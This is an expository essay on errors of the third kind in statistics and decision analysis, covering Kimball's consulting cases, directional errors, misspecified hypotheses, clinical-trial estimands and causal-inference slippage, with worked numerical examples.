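# Errors of the third kind: solving the wrong problem precisely

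## What the error of the third kind is

An error of the third kind, or Type III error, is a right answer to the wrong problem. The name follows from the Type I and Type II errors of statistical hypothesis testing, and since the 1940s authors have used it for several different mistakes. Decision scientists adopted one of these meanings from the late 1960s, and policy analysts now apply it to questions that involve no statistics.

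The management scientist Russell Ackoff more than once told a story that illustrates the error. The tenants of a large office building complained about its slow elevators. In the version given in SysCoI's *Ackoff’s lift and Rory Sutherland’s fantasy…* (2020), a consulting firm found that the average wait was too long and considered adding elevators, installing faster ones, or putting the existing ones under computer control. None of these was satisfactory, and the engineers declared the problem unsolvable. Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, explains that the building's rent could not justify the cost of any of the three. A junior member of staff then suggested putting mirrors in the elevator lobbies so that people could look at themselves and each other while they waited. The complaints stopped. The engineers may well have been right that no affordable change would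 make the elevators fast enough, but the tenants were complaining because they were bored.

Ackoff called the story a fable in his 1978 book, and it is best read that way. In a column from INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, a character remarks that nobody now knows who the clever analyst was. The versions also differ on an important point. In SysCoI's text, the consultants find the wait too long, while in Signal v. Noise's *Defining the problem of elevator waiting times* (2008), the man who thinks of the mirrors wonders why people complain about such a short wait. The story illustrates the error well enough, but it isn't evidence of how often people make it.

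### The first two kinds

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced the errors of the first and second kind. Both concern a null hypothesis, which is usually the claim that two things do not differ. A researcher calculates how often data at least as extreme as those observed would occur if the null hypothesis were true. If that frequency is below a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 5%, the researcher rejects the hypothesis and calls the result statistically significant.

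Suppose the manager of the building had paid for computer control and timed the elevators before and after. Her null hypothesis is that the average wait has not changed. If that is true but an unlucky sample of trips leads her to reject it, she commits a Type I error, or false positive. If the wait has changed and she fails to reject the hypothesis, she commits a Type II error, or false negative. Her threshold for rejecting the hypothesis limits the risk of a Type I error. The risk of a Type II error depends on the size of the true change, how much waits vary from trip to trip and how many trips she times. The power of the test is the chance of avoiding a Type II error.

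She could avoid both errors, show that the average wait had fallen by ten seconds, and still lose her tenants.

### One name, several mistakes

The earliest definition of an "error of the third kind" was a joke. Florence Nightingale David, a statistician who had worked with both Neyman and Pearson in London, ended a 1947 paper by defending herself against the charge of making such an error, by which she meant choosing a test to suit the sample.

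A year later the phrase acquired a technical meaning. Mosteller (1948), in *A k-Sample Slippage Test for an Extreme Population*, proposed a test for whether one of several populations has slipped towards higher values than the rest. Suppose a researcher takes large samples of equal size from the parts made by five machines. The researcher finds the sample with the largest single measurement and counts how many of its measurements, r, exceed everything in the other four samples. If the k populations are identical, the probability of a count of r or more is about k¹⁻ʳ, because each of the r largest measurements is equally likely to come from any of the k samples. The chance that they all come from one particular sample is therefore (1/k)ʳ, and there are k such samples. With five machines and a count of three, the probability is 1/25, or 4%, which is low enough to reject the null hypothesis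 at the usual threshold. But if machine B has slipped and the three largest parts came from machine D by chance, the researcher is right that the machines differ but wrong about which one has slipped. Mosteller described this as correctly rejecting the null hypothesis for the wrong reason.

The psychologist Henry Kaiser applied the idea to the most common case, a comparison of two things. His paper dates from 1960, according to both Wuensch (2005), in *Controlling Type III Errors*, and the blog Replication Index, though some accounts give 1966. The ordinary two-sided test has equality as its null hypothesis, so a researcher who rejects it can strictly conclude only that the two things differ. In practice, almost everyone also says which is larger, based on the sample. If the difference in the sample is in the wrong direction, the researcher correctly concludes that the two differ but names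 the wrong one as larger. The clearest name for this is a directional error, though some statisticians prefer "Type S", for sign.

Anyone who controls the true difference can compute how often directional errors occur. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) did so for search systems in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*. Researchers in that field compare two systems by running both on the same few dozen search topics and scoring the results. They can measure the difference only on those topics, so they don't know the true difference. Urbano and colleagues therefore fitted statistical models to the scores of pairs of real systems, then adjusted one of each pair so that its true average exceeded the other's by a chosen amount. They drew scores on new random topics from these models, 167,000 times for each size of difference, and ran the standard tests. Because they knew which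 system was better, they could count how often a test gave a significant result in favour of the worse one.

One of their settings had 50 topics and a true difference of 0.01 in average precision, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a system for ranking relevant documents first. There the t-test, the most popular test in the field, found the worse system significantly better in 0.69% of all comparisons. Only 9.47% of the comparisons reached significance, so about 7.3% of the significant results pointed the wrong way. Wuensch regards the risk of such an error as too small in most circumstances to bother with when planning a study, but the 7.3% rate is the relevant one for someone who reads mainly significant results. That rate is for a small difference and a modest sample, and the t-test made fewer such errors with more topics.

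Some statisticians would consider this error more important than Type I. Wuensch reports an argument by Serlin and Zumbo that, in an infinite population, two averages are never exactly equal. If so, a null hypothesis of equality is never true, so nobody can make a Type I error by rejecting it. The false conclusion left to guard against is one about the direction of the difference.

### Kimball's sense

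In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957), a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, defined the error as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem", a definition he called almost ludicrous. He left out wrong answers to wrong questions to give the consultant the benefit of the doubt. With some humour, he also set aside the case in which a consultant mistakes the problem, answers it wrongly, and so happens to solve the client's real problem. He attributed the error to poor communication. A research worker asks a question that has little bearing on the real problem, and the statistician, who has not found out enough about the work, answers it correctly. His examples came from consultations about subjects such as particle sizes and radiation doses.

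Directional errors and errors in Kimball's sense are both called errors of the third kind, but they have little else in common. A researcher who makes a directional error has asked a sensible question and drawn a false conclusion from the data, while one who makes Kimball's error may draw only true conclusions, but about the wrong problem. The simulations show that more data help with directional errors. They would not have helped Kimball's engineers, because timing ten thousand more elevator trips would only have measured more exactly something that was not the tenants' problem.

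Nobody can count errors of Kimball's kind the way Urbano and colleagues counted theirs, because their method relies on building the right answer into the simulation. When people disagree about which problem to solve, a simulation can supply the right one only by assuming one side's view. Counting real cases is not much more reliable. Kimball wrote that there is no way of knowing how many consultants have made the error, because the only instances that come to light are those somebody later corrects. A tally of corrected cases depends on how hard people looked as well as on how often they went wrong. Kimball guessed, only from his own experience, that few statisticians had avoided the error, especially early in their careers, and he was probably right.

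Howard Raiffa, a Harvard economist, brought the phrase into decision analysis with his 1968 textbook, *Decision Analysis*. Practitioners, he wrote, "all too often make errors of a third kind: solving the wrong problem." Writing from memory, he wrongly credited the idea to the statistician John Tukey, and later writers have repeated the mistake along with the quotation. The word "precisely" has also been added to Raiffa's definition, as in Wuensch's version, though it is not in his original sentence. It appears in the subtitle of a 2009 book by Ian Mitroff and Abraham Silvers on how people trick themselves into solving the wrong problems.

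By then Mitroff had been writing about the error for decades. Mitroff and Betz (1972), in *Dialectical Decision Theory*, took it to mean solving the wrong decision problem and proposed structured debate as a way to minimise it. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined it as the probability that someone has solved the wrong problem instead of the right one. They thought they could treat this probability mathematically, which is a stronger claim than Kimball ever made. They also traced the error to the way a problem is represented, rather than to two people failing to talk properly, as Kimball had, so a person working alone could make it too.

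Dunn finds all these definitions vague and defines the error more narrowly, as solving the wrong problem by using a method that does not fit the level of the problem. He means, for example, an analyst who applies an optimising technique before anyone has agreed on what to optimise. That failure is common, but the definition is too narrow. It excludes most of Kimball's cases, in which consultants mistook one well-defined statistical problem for another at the same level. From here on, "error of the third kind" has Kimball's meaning, a right answer to the wrong problem, and Kaiser's mistake is called a "directional error".

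People have also proposed errors of a fourth kind, including solving the right problem too late (Raiffa, joking) and misinterpreting a correctly rejected hypothesis (Marascuilo and Levin, 1970). None is generally accepted.

### What makes a problem the wrong one

To call a problem wrong, one must compare it with the problem situation, the philosopher John Dewey's term for the unsettled state of affairs that prompts inquiry before anyone has said what the problem is. In the office building, this consisted of complaints, threats to move out and a worried manager. Ackoff held that people abstract problems from such situations by analysis, and Dunn follows him in denying that problems exist in the world ready-made.

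Analysis produces a formulation, which states what is to be found out or achieved and what counts as an answer. The engineers' formulation was to shorten the average wait at a cost the rents could cover, and any option that met both conditions would have been an answer. The mirrors came from a formulation that started from the same situation but aimed to make the wait less tedious, and its test was whether the complaints stopped. A formulation is wrong when a correct answer to it would leave the situation as unresolved as before.

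This test is harder to apply than the fable suggests. In Dunn's telling, the slow elevators were also harming the employees' work, and a mirror doesn't shorten the wait. A landlord who wants to keep tenants can consider the problem solved, but an employer who pays people while they wait may think the engineers had the right problem and only lacked a cheap enough solution. Dunn calls the mirror formulation correct and the others errors of the third kind, but that is true only if the complaints were the whole problem.

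Disagreement of this sort is typical of an ill-structured problem, one whose goals, options or tests of success are not settled in advance. Walter Reitman wrote of "ill-defined" problems in 1964, and Herbert Simon made "ill-structured" the usual word in 1973. "Wicked problem", from the planning literature, means much the same and is now more common than either. Dunn's example is the canals of Florida, where the water is rising faster than people expected. An analyst can make the problem look well-structured by writing an equation that relates the height of the water to the number of spillways and the level in the holding pools. But the equation leaves out that residents dispute how far the sea is rising, that some refuse to pay for spillways, and that they disagree on how pure the stored water must be to count as drinkable.

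Simon did not think such problems needed methods of their own. His example was an architect designing a custom house for which no standard plans exist. The architect has to settle the floor plan, the number of storeys and the materials, and keeps going back to the client to check that they mean the same thing by "custom". The problem acquires its structure in the course of the work. Dunn disagrees about the methods, because a method such as cost-benefit analysis can compare options once somebody has listed them but cannot produce the list or the goals. Simon still describes well how a problem acquires structure, and his example shows how the error can happen. An architect who stops consulting the client will still end up with a well-structured problem and may solve it very well, but the design will be for a house the client never wanted.

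## How a correct analysis answers the wrong question

Kimball illustrated his definition with four consultations, mostly from his own experience and mostly in biology. He left open whether any of the mistakes were his own. In each case a statistician did sound work on the problem as he understood it, but asking the client one more question would have changed the work.

### Three questions nobody asked

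An engineer studying corrosion wanted to know the distribution of particle sizes in a material. He was willing to assume a normal distribution, or bell curve, but his method could not detect particles smaller than 0.7. He brought a statistician a list of 19 sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance when the smallest values are missing. The statistician was busy and handed him a reprint on truncated normal distributions, which deals with exactly that problem.

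The engineer had a different question. He had mixed the particles into a liquid and measured how their concentration at a certain level fell as they settled. Large particles sink faster, so the time since the start determines a diameter, and the concentration at that time gives the percentages of particles larger and smaller than that diameter. The 19 sizes were therefore set by his choice of measurement times, and what he had measured was the percentages at those sizes. He needed probit analysis, which fits a normal curve to percentages recorded at chosen points. Asking him which numbers he had chosen and which he had measured would have revealed this. Another clue was that the last ten sizes on the list go down in equal steps of 0.1, which would be unlikely in a random sample of particles.

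A research worker had computed two correlation coefficients, which measure how closely pairs of variables move together, and wanted to test whether the true correlations were equal. He telephoned a statistician friend, who disliked long calls and quickly recommended the z-transformation, a standard way of comparing correlations from two independent samples. The statistician later learned that both correlations came from the same observations, one between x and z and the other between y and z. The worker needed a test by Harold Hotelling that also takes account of the correlation between x and y. The statistician would have known this if he had asked whether the two correlations came from separate samples.

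This mistake can lead a researcher to miss a real difference as well as to find a false one. Suppose neither x nor y is related to z, but x and y have a correlation of 0.75. In large samples, the gap between the two sample correlations with z varies only half as much as the ordinary test assumes, so the researcher will reject equality too rarely. If x and y are negatively correlated, the gap varies more than the test assumes, and the researcher will reject equality too often.

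In Kimball's last example, a geneticist working with bacteriophage T4, a virus that infects bacteria, wanted to test whether two genetic markers occurred independently in the virus's offspring. He had counted plaques, the clear spots that viruses leave on a layer of bacteria, for all four types of offspring. He asked a young biometrician how to do the test when he had to estimate two probabilities from the same data. He mentioned in passing that he had many more counts from a second run, but that they were probably of little use because they did not cover all four types. The biometrician ignored the remark and computed a correct test on the complete run, but the result left the geneticist in doubt.

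The type missing from the second run was the parental one. It makes up about 90% of the offspring, so counting it takes most of the labour, yet it carries little information about independence. The geneticist remembered that he had left it out for that reason, and went back to ask whether the two runs could be combined. They could, and the joint test satisfied him that he had no reason to suspect a lack of independence. The biometrician could have reached this answer the first time by asking why the geneticist had done the second run. Kimball calls this an error of omission, since the first answer was a right answer to the right problem, though not the best one. That stretches his own definition. The case fits it better if we take the problem to be what all the geneticist's counts show about independence, because the biometrician answered for only one of the two runs.

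### The corrected neutron dose

Another geneticist wanted to compare the effects of neutrons and gamma rays. He exposed one group of organisms to graded doses of gamma rays from radioactive cobalt, and another to graded doses of neutrons from a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Earlier experiments had shown that mutation frequency rises linearly with dose, so he planned to compare the slopes of the two lines. Gamma rays made up about 7% of the dose from the cyclotron, and he told the statistician that he had "corrected" the neutron doses for this. He asked for and received estimates of the two slopes and a test of the difference between them.

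His correction had consisted of reducing each neutron dose by 7%. But the organisms had still received the gamma rays, and the mutations that those rays caused were still in his counts. Let w be the full dose, g the true gamma slope, b the true neutron slope and a the mutation frequency without radiation. The frequency in the neutron experiment is then

a + g(0.07w) + b(0.93w).

The statistician fitted a line to these frequencies against the corrected dose, v = 0.93w. In terms of v, the same expression is

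a + (b + (0.07/0.93)g)v.

The slope he fitted was therefore the true neutron slope plus 0.07/0.93, or 0.075, times the gamma slope.

Suppose the two kinds of radiation are equally potent and both true slopes are 1. The gamma line then has a slope of 1 and the neutron line a slope of 1.075, so the analysis contains a false difference of 0.075. The effect of this false difference depends on the standard error of the estimated difference, which is the typical size of its chance error. The standard error halves each time the amount of data quadruples. The figures below assume that it was 0.10 in the original experiment.

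| Amount of data | Standard error | False difference, in standard errors | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 0.10 | 0.75 | 12% |
| 4 times as much | 0.05 | 1.5 | 32% |
| 16 times as much | 0.025 | 3.0 | 85% |

Without the mistake, every value in the last column would be 5%. A larger experiment measures the slope against the corrected dose more precisely, which makes the wrong answer about neutrons look more certain.

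Nothing in the data would have revealed the mistake. Mutations still rise in a straight line with the corrected dose, so a check of the fit would have found no fault. The statistician had tested whether the repeated measurements at each dose agreed, and they did. He needed to ask what the geneticist had corrected, and Kimball thought the statistician could have understood the answer without learning much about radiation.

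The geneticist would have done better to leave the dose unadjusted. Plotted against the full dose, the neutron line has a slope of 0.07g + 0.93b, which equals 1 when both true slopes are 1. The comparison would have understated any real difference by 7% without creating a false one. To estimate the neutron slope itself, Kimball's statistician eventually fitted both experiments together, using the first of the two expressions above. The two estimated slopes were then no longer independent, so his new test had to allow for that. Kimball reports only that the estimates and standard errors came out "somewhat different".

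The difference is easy to see in a more contaminated beam. In *Experimentally determined relative biological effectiveness of cyclotron-based epithermal neutrons*, Hu, Suzuki and colleagues (2023) tested a beam built for cancer treatment, with gamma rays making up 28.25% of its dose. The dose that left 10% of human tongue cancer cells from one line alive was 5.50 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) of pure gamma rays, or 2.90 gray of the beam, made up of 2.08 gray of neutrons and 0.82 gray of gamma rays. They subtracted the gamma rays' share of the effect as well as their share of the dose. The neutrons therefore had the same effect as 5.50 − 0.82 = 4.68 gray of gamma rays, which made them 2.25 times as effective. Correcting only the dose, as the geneticist did, would give 5.50/2.08, or 2.64, which is 17% too high. For normal skin cells they report 1.90, and correcting only the dose would give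 2.30, which is 21% too high.

These calculations assume that the effects of the two radiations add up. Specialists make the same assumption when they estimate doses from chromosome damage. The model in *Simplified Bayesian method*, which follows the International Atomic Energy Agency, adds a neutron term to the gamma terms as Kimball's does, but it also includes the square of the gamma dose.

### Two correct summaries

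Kimball's clients had each left something out or passed over it too quickly, but the same error can occur when everyone has all the facts. In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, Hand (1994) describes an English and a French researcher who compare two types of car, using the same two cars of each type. The cars of the first type run 1 and 4 miles on a gallon, and both cars of the second type run 2. The English researcher averages miles per gallon, gets 2.5 against 2.0, and prefers the first type. The French researcher averages gallons per mile, gets 0.625 against 0.5, and prefers the second. Both calculations are correct. Hand suggests that drivers usually want to know how much petrol a given journey will take, in which case only the French researcher has answered their question.

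The choice of a test can have the same effect. To compare two treatments, researchers often give each to a separate group and apply the Wilcoxon test. Roughly speaking, the test assesses whether a random patient on treatment A tends to score higher than a different random patient on B. A doctor is more likely to want to know whether the next patient would score higher on A than on B. Hand points out that these two questions can have opposite answers. In an invented example, three equally common types of patient would score 1, 3 and 6 on treatment A and 2, 4 and 0 on treatment B. Two of the three types do better on B, but if every score on A is compared with every score on B, the A score is higher in six of the nine comparisons. A large enough trial would almost certainly favour A, although B is better for most patients.

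Hand asserts that much statistical work is misdirected in this way. His examples, several from published papers, show that the error happens in serious work but not how common it is.

### When neither hypothesis is true

Unlike the analyses discussed so far, some tests exclude the true answer from the possibilities they consider. A researcher who tests a drug at rising doses may assume that the response can only stay level or rise. The null hypothesis is then that all doses have the same average response, and the alternative is that the average rises at least once and never falls as the dose increases. This assumption makes the test more powerful, but it excludes every pattern in which the response falls. Davidov (2026), in *Safe hypotheses testing with application to order restricted inference*, proves that under many of these excluded patterns, the probability that the standard test rejects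 the null hypothesis tends to one as the sample grows. In those cases, a researcher with a large sample who treats rejection of the null as grounds for accepting the alternative will almost certainly accept something false.

Davidov's simplest example has three groups of equal size with true averages of 0, 3 and 1, so the response rises and then falls. The standard test compares how well the best level pattern and the best pattern that never falls fit the data. The best level pattern puts all three groups at 4/3, with squared errors totaling about 4.7. The best pattern that never falls pools the second and third groups at their average of 2, giving 0, 2 and 2, with squared errors totaling 2. The test statistic grows in proportion to the sample size times this reduction in squared error, so with enough data the researcher will correctly reject equality but wrongly conclude that the response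 never falls. When the response rises and then falls, this error occurs whenever the first average is lower than the mean of the other two. It would not occur with averages of 2, 3 and 0, because no pattern that never falls fits them better than a level one.

A correctly computed test can point to a benefit even when most of the treated subjects got worse. Davidov reanalyses a small table from a 1998 paper by Cohen and Sackrowitz. Of the 15 treated subjects, 8 got worse, 3 stayed the same and 4 got better. Of the 17 controls, none got worse, 16 stayed the same and one got better. A test of "no difference" against "treatment shifts outcomes upwards" rejects "no difference" with a p-value of 0.01, so a researcher who had ruled out harm in advance would report a benefit.

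Davidov's remedy is a preliminary test of whether the truth could lie in either hypothesis. If the data pass, the researcher has a "certificate of validity" and runs the main test. If they fail, the researcher stops and reconsiders the assumptions. The data in the table fail, with a p-value of 0.001. In simulations with two outcomes, one better and one worse, the ordinary test accepted the false claim of all-round improvement in 35% of samples of 10, 62% of samples of 20 and 95% of samples of 50. Adding a preliminary test at the 5% level reduced the rate for samples of 50 to 4%. The protection is weaker when the truth lies just outside the alternative hypothesis. In one such setting, researchers using both tests would still have accepted the false claim in 75% of samples of 50.

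Davidov calls these mistakes Type III errors, by which he means rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is false too. Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, uses the term in much the same way and argues that misspecified models, which do not adequately describe the process behind the data, raise the rate of these errors. Many researchers believe that misspecification instead raises the rate of Type I errors, so that a test with a 5% threshold gives false positives more than 5% of the time. Rubin disagrees because a Type I error rate describes an imaginary series of samples in which the null hypothesis is true and random sampling is the only source of error. In Rubin's view, a misspecified model does not change what would happen in that series, but means that the researcher is not in that situation.

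He takes his definition from Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, but they count the errors differently. For them, when both models are wrong, a researcher makes a Type I error by rejecting the one closer to the truth. Their example is equivalent to tossing a biased coin. The null hypothesis is that it lands heads 75% of the time, the alternative is 50%, and the truth is 65%, which is slightly closer to 75% on their measure of distance. As the number of tosses grows, the proportion of heads settles near 65%, the data become less compatible with 75%, and the researcher rejects the null hypothesis in favour of a worse one. By their formula, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has about a 73% chance of making this error after 100 tosses and more than a 99% chance after 400.

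The two papers differ only in terminology, since on either account the 5% threshold offers no protection when the truth lies outside both hypotheses. Rubin's way of counting is more useful for judging a research question because it separates bad luck in sampling from a fault in the formulation. The threshold limits bad luck to 5% however much data there is, but more data made the fault worse in the coin example.

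Dennis and colleagues note that widening the hypotheses to "at least 75%" and "below 75%" solves the problem with the coin, because one of the two must then be true as long as the tosses are independent and the coin doesn't change. But this would not have helped the geneticist with the neutron beam, because his statistician's analysis already allowed for every possible pair of slopes. His problem was that one of the two slopes described the wrong quantity.

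### Causes, a remedy and the missing count

Kimball blamed both parties for the poor communication behind these errors. A research worker may think the statistician knows too little about the subject to follow a full explanation, or may still be unclear about his own ideas and fear that a mathematician will confuse him. Some know a little statistics and feel able to state the question themselves, while others don't want to take up the consultant's time. But Kimball was harder on his own profession. He blamed both men for the telephone call but mainly the statistician for the neutron analysis, and he compared a consultant who makes such an error to a physician who gives arsenic instead of aspirin.

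His examples suggest that the statisticians' listening was more at fault than the geneticists' explanations. The geneticist with the neutron beam said that he had corrected the dose, and the one with the plaques said that he had more data. Each had volunteered the fact that mattered, but neither statistician asked about it.

Hand also holds client and statistician jointly responsible, but he describes another cause that better conversation would not remove. Statisticians choose a technique for its solid history, sound mathematics or available software, and then answer whatever question it fits. He says turning a client's concern into a statistical question is one of the hardest parts of an analysis, and he cites a suggestion that a statistician needs at least three years of work in a field to become competent in it. If that is right, a few good questions will catch the simpler errors, like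 those in Kimball's cases, but miss many others.

As a remedy, Kimball proposed supervised practice. He considered a licence like a doctor's, with a year's internship and an examination, but dismissed it as impracticable. His model was the training of schoolteachers, who leave the campus to teach under an experienced colleague. He argued that statistics students should likewise work with consulting groups in government and industry as a requirement of the degree. Some departments already let students sit in on consultations, but the students said little, and some staff complained that clients were reluctant to talk in front of them. Kimball cited the experience of the teachers' colleges but offered no evidence that internships reduce the error, and he admitted that nobody knew how best to arrange them. Practice also teaches people most when they discover their mistakes, and a consultant who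 has solved the wrong problem usually doesn't find out.

Kimball thought that for every error of this kind that somebody corrects, many must go unnoticed. In three of his four cases, the correction depended partly on luck. The engineer came back only because a figure he calculated fell far outside the range of a table in the reprint. The two friends happened to attend the same seminar, and the geneticist with the plaques happened to reconsider why he had done his second run.

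Ten known cases could mean that people caught half of 20 errors or 1% of 1,000. The known cases are also likely to be unrepresentative, because clients go back to the statistician about impossible figures but not plausible ones. The neutron analysis gave a plausible answer, which more data would have made more convincing.

To count the errors, someone would have to look for them in consultations that seemed to go well. Hospital doctors have done something similar with "curbside" consultations, in which one doctor informally asks another for advice about a patient, much as Kimball's research worker telephoned his friend. *Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (2013) compared the information doctors gave when asking for such advice with what a full consultation on the same patient found. It also compared the advice from the two consultations. According to NEJM Clinician,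 the study involved 18 hospital physicians and 47 patients, and a different physician did the full consultation within a few hours.

A statistics department could do the same by having a second consultant interview a random sample of clients at length, without knowing what the first had recommended. This would find errors that no client had complained about, but it would miss any that both consultants made. Where the consultants disagreed, someone would have to decide which one had understood the problem.

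## Stating exactly what is to be found out

A second consultant can discover a misunderstood question only after the first has answered it. An easier check is to write down exactly what quantity the work should deliver before choosing a method. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand, the procedure for calculating it the estimator, and the resulting number the estimate. Kimball's geneticist would have had to write something like "extra mutations per unit of neutron dose, with no gamma rays", and the last four words might have prompted the question about gamma rays that nobody asked.

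### One trial, two statements

Drug regulators have detailed guidance for writing such a statement. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) is the nonbinding American edition of a guideline completed in 2019 by the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of regulators and drug companies. A company that follows it specifies the treatment and what it is compared with, the population of patients, the variable measured in each patient, and the summary used to compare the groups, such as a difference in averages. The company also has to decide how to handle "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment starts and change what a measurement means or whether it exists, as when a patient stops the drug, takes another one or dies.

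Consider an invented trial of a diabetes drug. Patients take either the drug or a placebo in addition to metformin, a standard treatment, and doctors may give a rescue drug to anyone whose blood sugar stays too high. A bad statement of the aim would be:

> To assess whether the drug is effective at controlling blood sugar in type 2 diabetes.

A good one would be:

> The quantity to be found is the difference in average change in HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) over 26 weeks between patients assigned the drug and patients assigned a placebo, both in addition to metformin. The patients are adults with type 2 diabetes whose HbA1c is above 7.5% on metformin. The comparison includes all of them, whether or not they stop the assigned treatment or take the rescue drug.

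The final clause can change the answer considerably. Suppose that the drug lowers HbA1c by 1.0 points, the placebo does nothing, and the rescue drug lowers it by a further 1.0 points in anyone who takes it. If 10% of the drug group and 40% of the placebo group need rescue, HbA1c falls by an average of 1.1 points in the drug group and 0.4 in the placebo group, a difference of 0.7. Without the rescue drug, the difference would have been 1.0. A health service that always has a rescue drug available needs the 0.7 figure, while a pharmacologist interested in what the drug does by itself needs the 1.0. The bad statement fits both, so the company could choose between them after seeing the data.

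These two ways of dealing with rescue are the guideline's "treatment policy" and "hypothetical" strategies. A company could also count needing rescue as a treatment failure, use only the measurements taken before rescue, or restrict the question to patients who would not need rescue. Each choice defines a different estimand.

*Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) lists what members of an industry working group still found unclear after more than five years of using the guideline. The phrase "clinical question of interest" is at the top of the list. The estimand is supposed to make this question precise, but the guideline does not define the phrase. The members also found it hard to involve clinicians, many of whom think of estimands as a statistical matter. Some companies told them that regulators had agreed to one estimand,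 then asked for another when reviewing the results and gave the new one more weight.

These experiences come from one group, not a survey. But the complaint about the clinical question points to a limit of the check. A template makes a question exact without showing that it is the right one. The good statement above would still describe the wrong problem for a patient who mainly wants to avoid a heart attack.

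### Five steps and two places to go wrong

*Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (Sarvet, Stensrud and Wen, 2023) divides an analysis of cause and effect into five steps. The Oregon health insurance lottery can illustrate them. The state drew lots to decide which low-income adults could enrol in Medicaid (public health insurance).

1. Choice of parameter: the investigator chooses the quantity to learn, such as the average effect of Medicaid on the chance of seeing a primary care doctor, across everyone in the study.
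2. Choice of model: the investigator makes assumptions about how the data arose, for instance that winning the lottery affects visits to the doctor only by way of insurance.
3. Identification: the investigator shows that, under those assumptions, some combination of things one can observe equals the chosen quantity.
4. Choice of estimator: the investigator picks a procedure for calculating that combination from a sample.
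5. Interpretation: the investigator puts the result into words.

Sarvet and colleagues place the error of the third kind at the first of five steps. An investigator who makes it may still carry out the other four steps properly, including describing the result. Identity slippage occurs at the last step, interpretation. The investigator estimates one quantity because it requires only believable assumptions, then makes a claim that holds only for another quantity, which requires stronger assumptions. The most familiar case is treating an association as a cause. Their example is an analysis comparing two stroke drugs that avoided words like "effect" but still concluded that one was as safe as the other.

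A less obvious mistake with the Oregon lottery is to take Medicaid's effect on some people for its effect on everyone. Some winners never enrolled, and some losers obtained Medicaid in other ways. The lottery therefore shows Medicaid's effect only on "compliers", people who would have Medicaid if they won and not otherwise. The average effect among compliers is called the local average treatment effect, or LATE. Locher, Stensrud and Sarvet (2025), in *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables*, estimate it at 0.19, which means that Medicaid made compliers 19 percentage points more likely to see a primary care doctor at least once. They also calculated from the data that the average effect among everyone in the study could be anything from −0.29 to 0.42.

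The range is so wide because most people in the study were not compliers. For those who would have had Medicaid either way, the data show how often they saw a doctor with it but not how often they would have done so without it. For those who would have gone without it either way, the reverse is true. Since the outcome is a yes or a no, the average effect in each of these groups could lie anywhere in a range one unit wide. The width of the overall range, 0.71, is therefore the share of people who were not compliers, and compliers made up only 29%. The average for everyone is

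0.29 × 0.19 + 0.71u,

where u is the unknown average effect on everyone else. It is negative if u is below about −0.08. Few people would expect insurance to keep patients away from doctors, so the true average is probably positive, but this judgement comes from outside the data.

Suppose a legislator wants to know what Medicaid would do for everyone in the study. A researcher who reports the 0.19 as the effect on compliers has correctly answered a different question. If the researcher instead reports that Medicaid raises the chance of seeing a doctor by 19 points, that claim addresses the legislator's question, but the analysis does not support it. This second error, slippage, is harder to notice because the conclusion matches the question.

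### Counting the slips

Slippage is also much easier to count than the errors Kimball described. A published paper contains both the quantity its authors estimated and the claims they made about it, so a reviewer can compare the two without knowing the truth about the subject.

Sarvet and colleagues did this for a quantity used to study how causes work. Suppose that moving to a better neighbourhood changes which schools adolescents attend and whether they use drugs. A researcher may ask how much the move would affect drug use if each adolescent kept the school environment they would have had without moving. No experiment can show this directly, and the assumptions needed to estimate it often fail. Statisticians have therefore proposed a substitute, in which each adolescent gets a school environment drawn at random from those the group would have had without moving. Estimating the substitute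 requires weaker assumptions, but the direct effect and the effect through schools no longer generally add up to the total effect of the move. A researcher who uses it therefore cannot say what percentage of the total effect comes through schools.

They found 16 applied papers that used this substitute. Of the 14 that gave a reason for choosing it, 12 cited the weaker assumptions needed to estimate it. Only five of the 16 named the substitute in the abstract. The table gives the number of papers with slippage in each part, excluding those that made no relevant claim there.

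| Part of the paper | Papers with slippage |
|---|---|
| Results, in the abstract | 13 of 15 |
| Results, in the main text | 9 of 16 |
| Conclusions, in the abstract | 12 of 13 |
| Discussion or conclusions, in the main text | 11 of 15 |

Sarvet and colleagues do not give the number of papers with slippage in at least one part, but the first row implies that it was at least 13. Eight of the papers had an author who had helped to develop the method, and even so, six of those eight slipped in the discussion. However, a part counted as slippage if nothing in it made clear which quantity the authors meant, so some of these papers may have been vague rather than wrong.

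In a larger review, this time on the LATE, Locher and colleagues examined 309 studies published between 2019 and 2023 in 20 leading journals of economics, political science, epidemiology and medicine. In 281 (91%), the researchers estimated the LATE without expressing any particular interest in compliers. In another 18 they did express such an interest, and in ten they estimated the average effect for everyone. None of the researchers tried to estimate a range like the one from −0.29 to 0.42.

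Of the 299 studies that estimated the local average treatment effect (LATE), 183 (61%) made at least one claim that fits only the average effect for everyone. Typically they gave the size of an effect without saying whom it applied to. Locher classified all the studies alone, and assumed that researchers wanted the average effect for everyone unless they said otherwise. The 91% figure depends heavily on this assumption, but the 61% figure does not, because it comes from comparing what researchers estimated with what they claimed.

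This review also contains some evidence that naming the quantity helps. Among studies whose methods sections said that the LATE applies only locally, a third slipped, compared with about 70% of the rest, as calculated from the published counts. Researchers who define their quantity may be more careful in general, so the difference does not show how much requiring a definition would help. A definition in the methods section is not enough, though, since many studies that gave one still slipped.

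### Is a neighbouring quantity better than none?

Some economists and statisticians defend pursuing what Hand called "mathematically tractable alternatives" to the researcher's question. The economist Guido Imbens, who introduced the local average treatment effect (LATE) with Joshua Angrist in 1994, later recalled that "we started by asking what we could identify under reasonable assumptions" (quoted by Locher and colleagues). Angus Deaton objected that researchers who work this way let their method determine what they estimate and then declare that this is what they were looking for. James Heckman and Sergio Urzúa wanted an honest discussion of the limits of the data instead.

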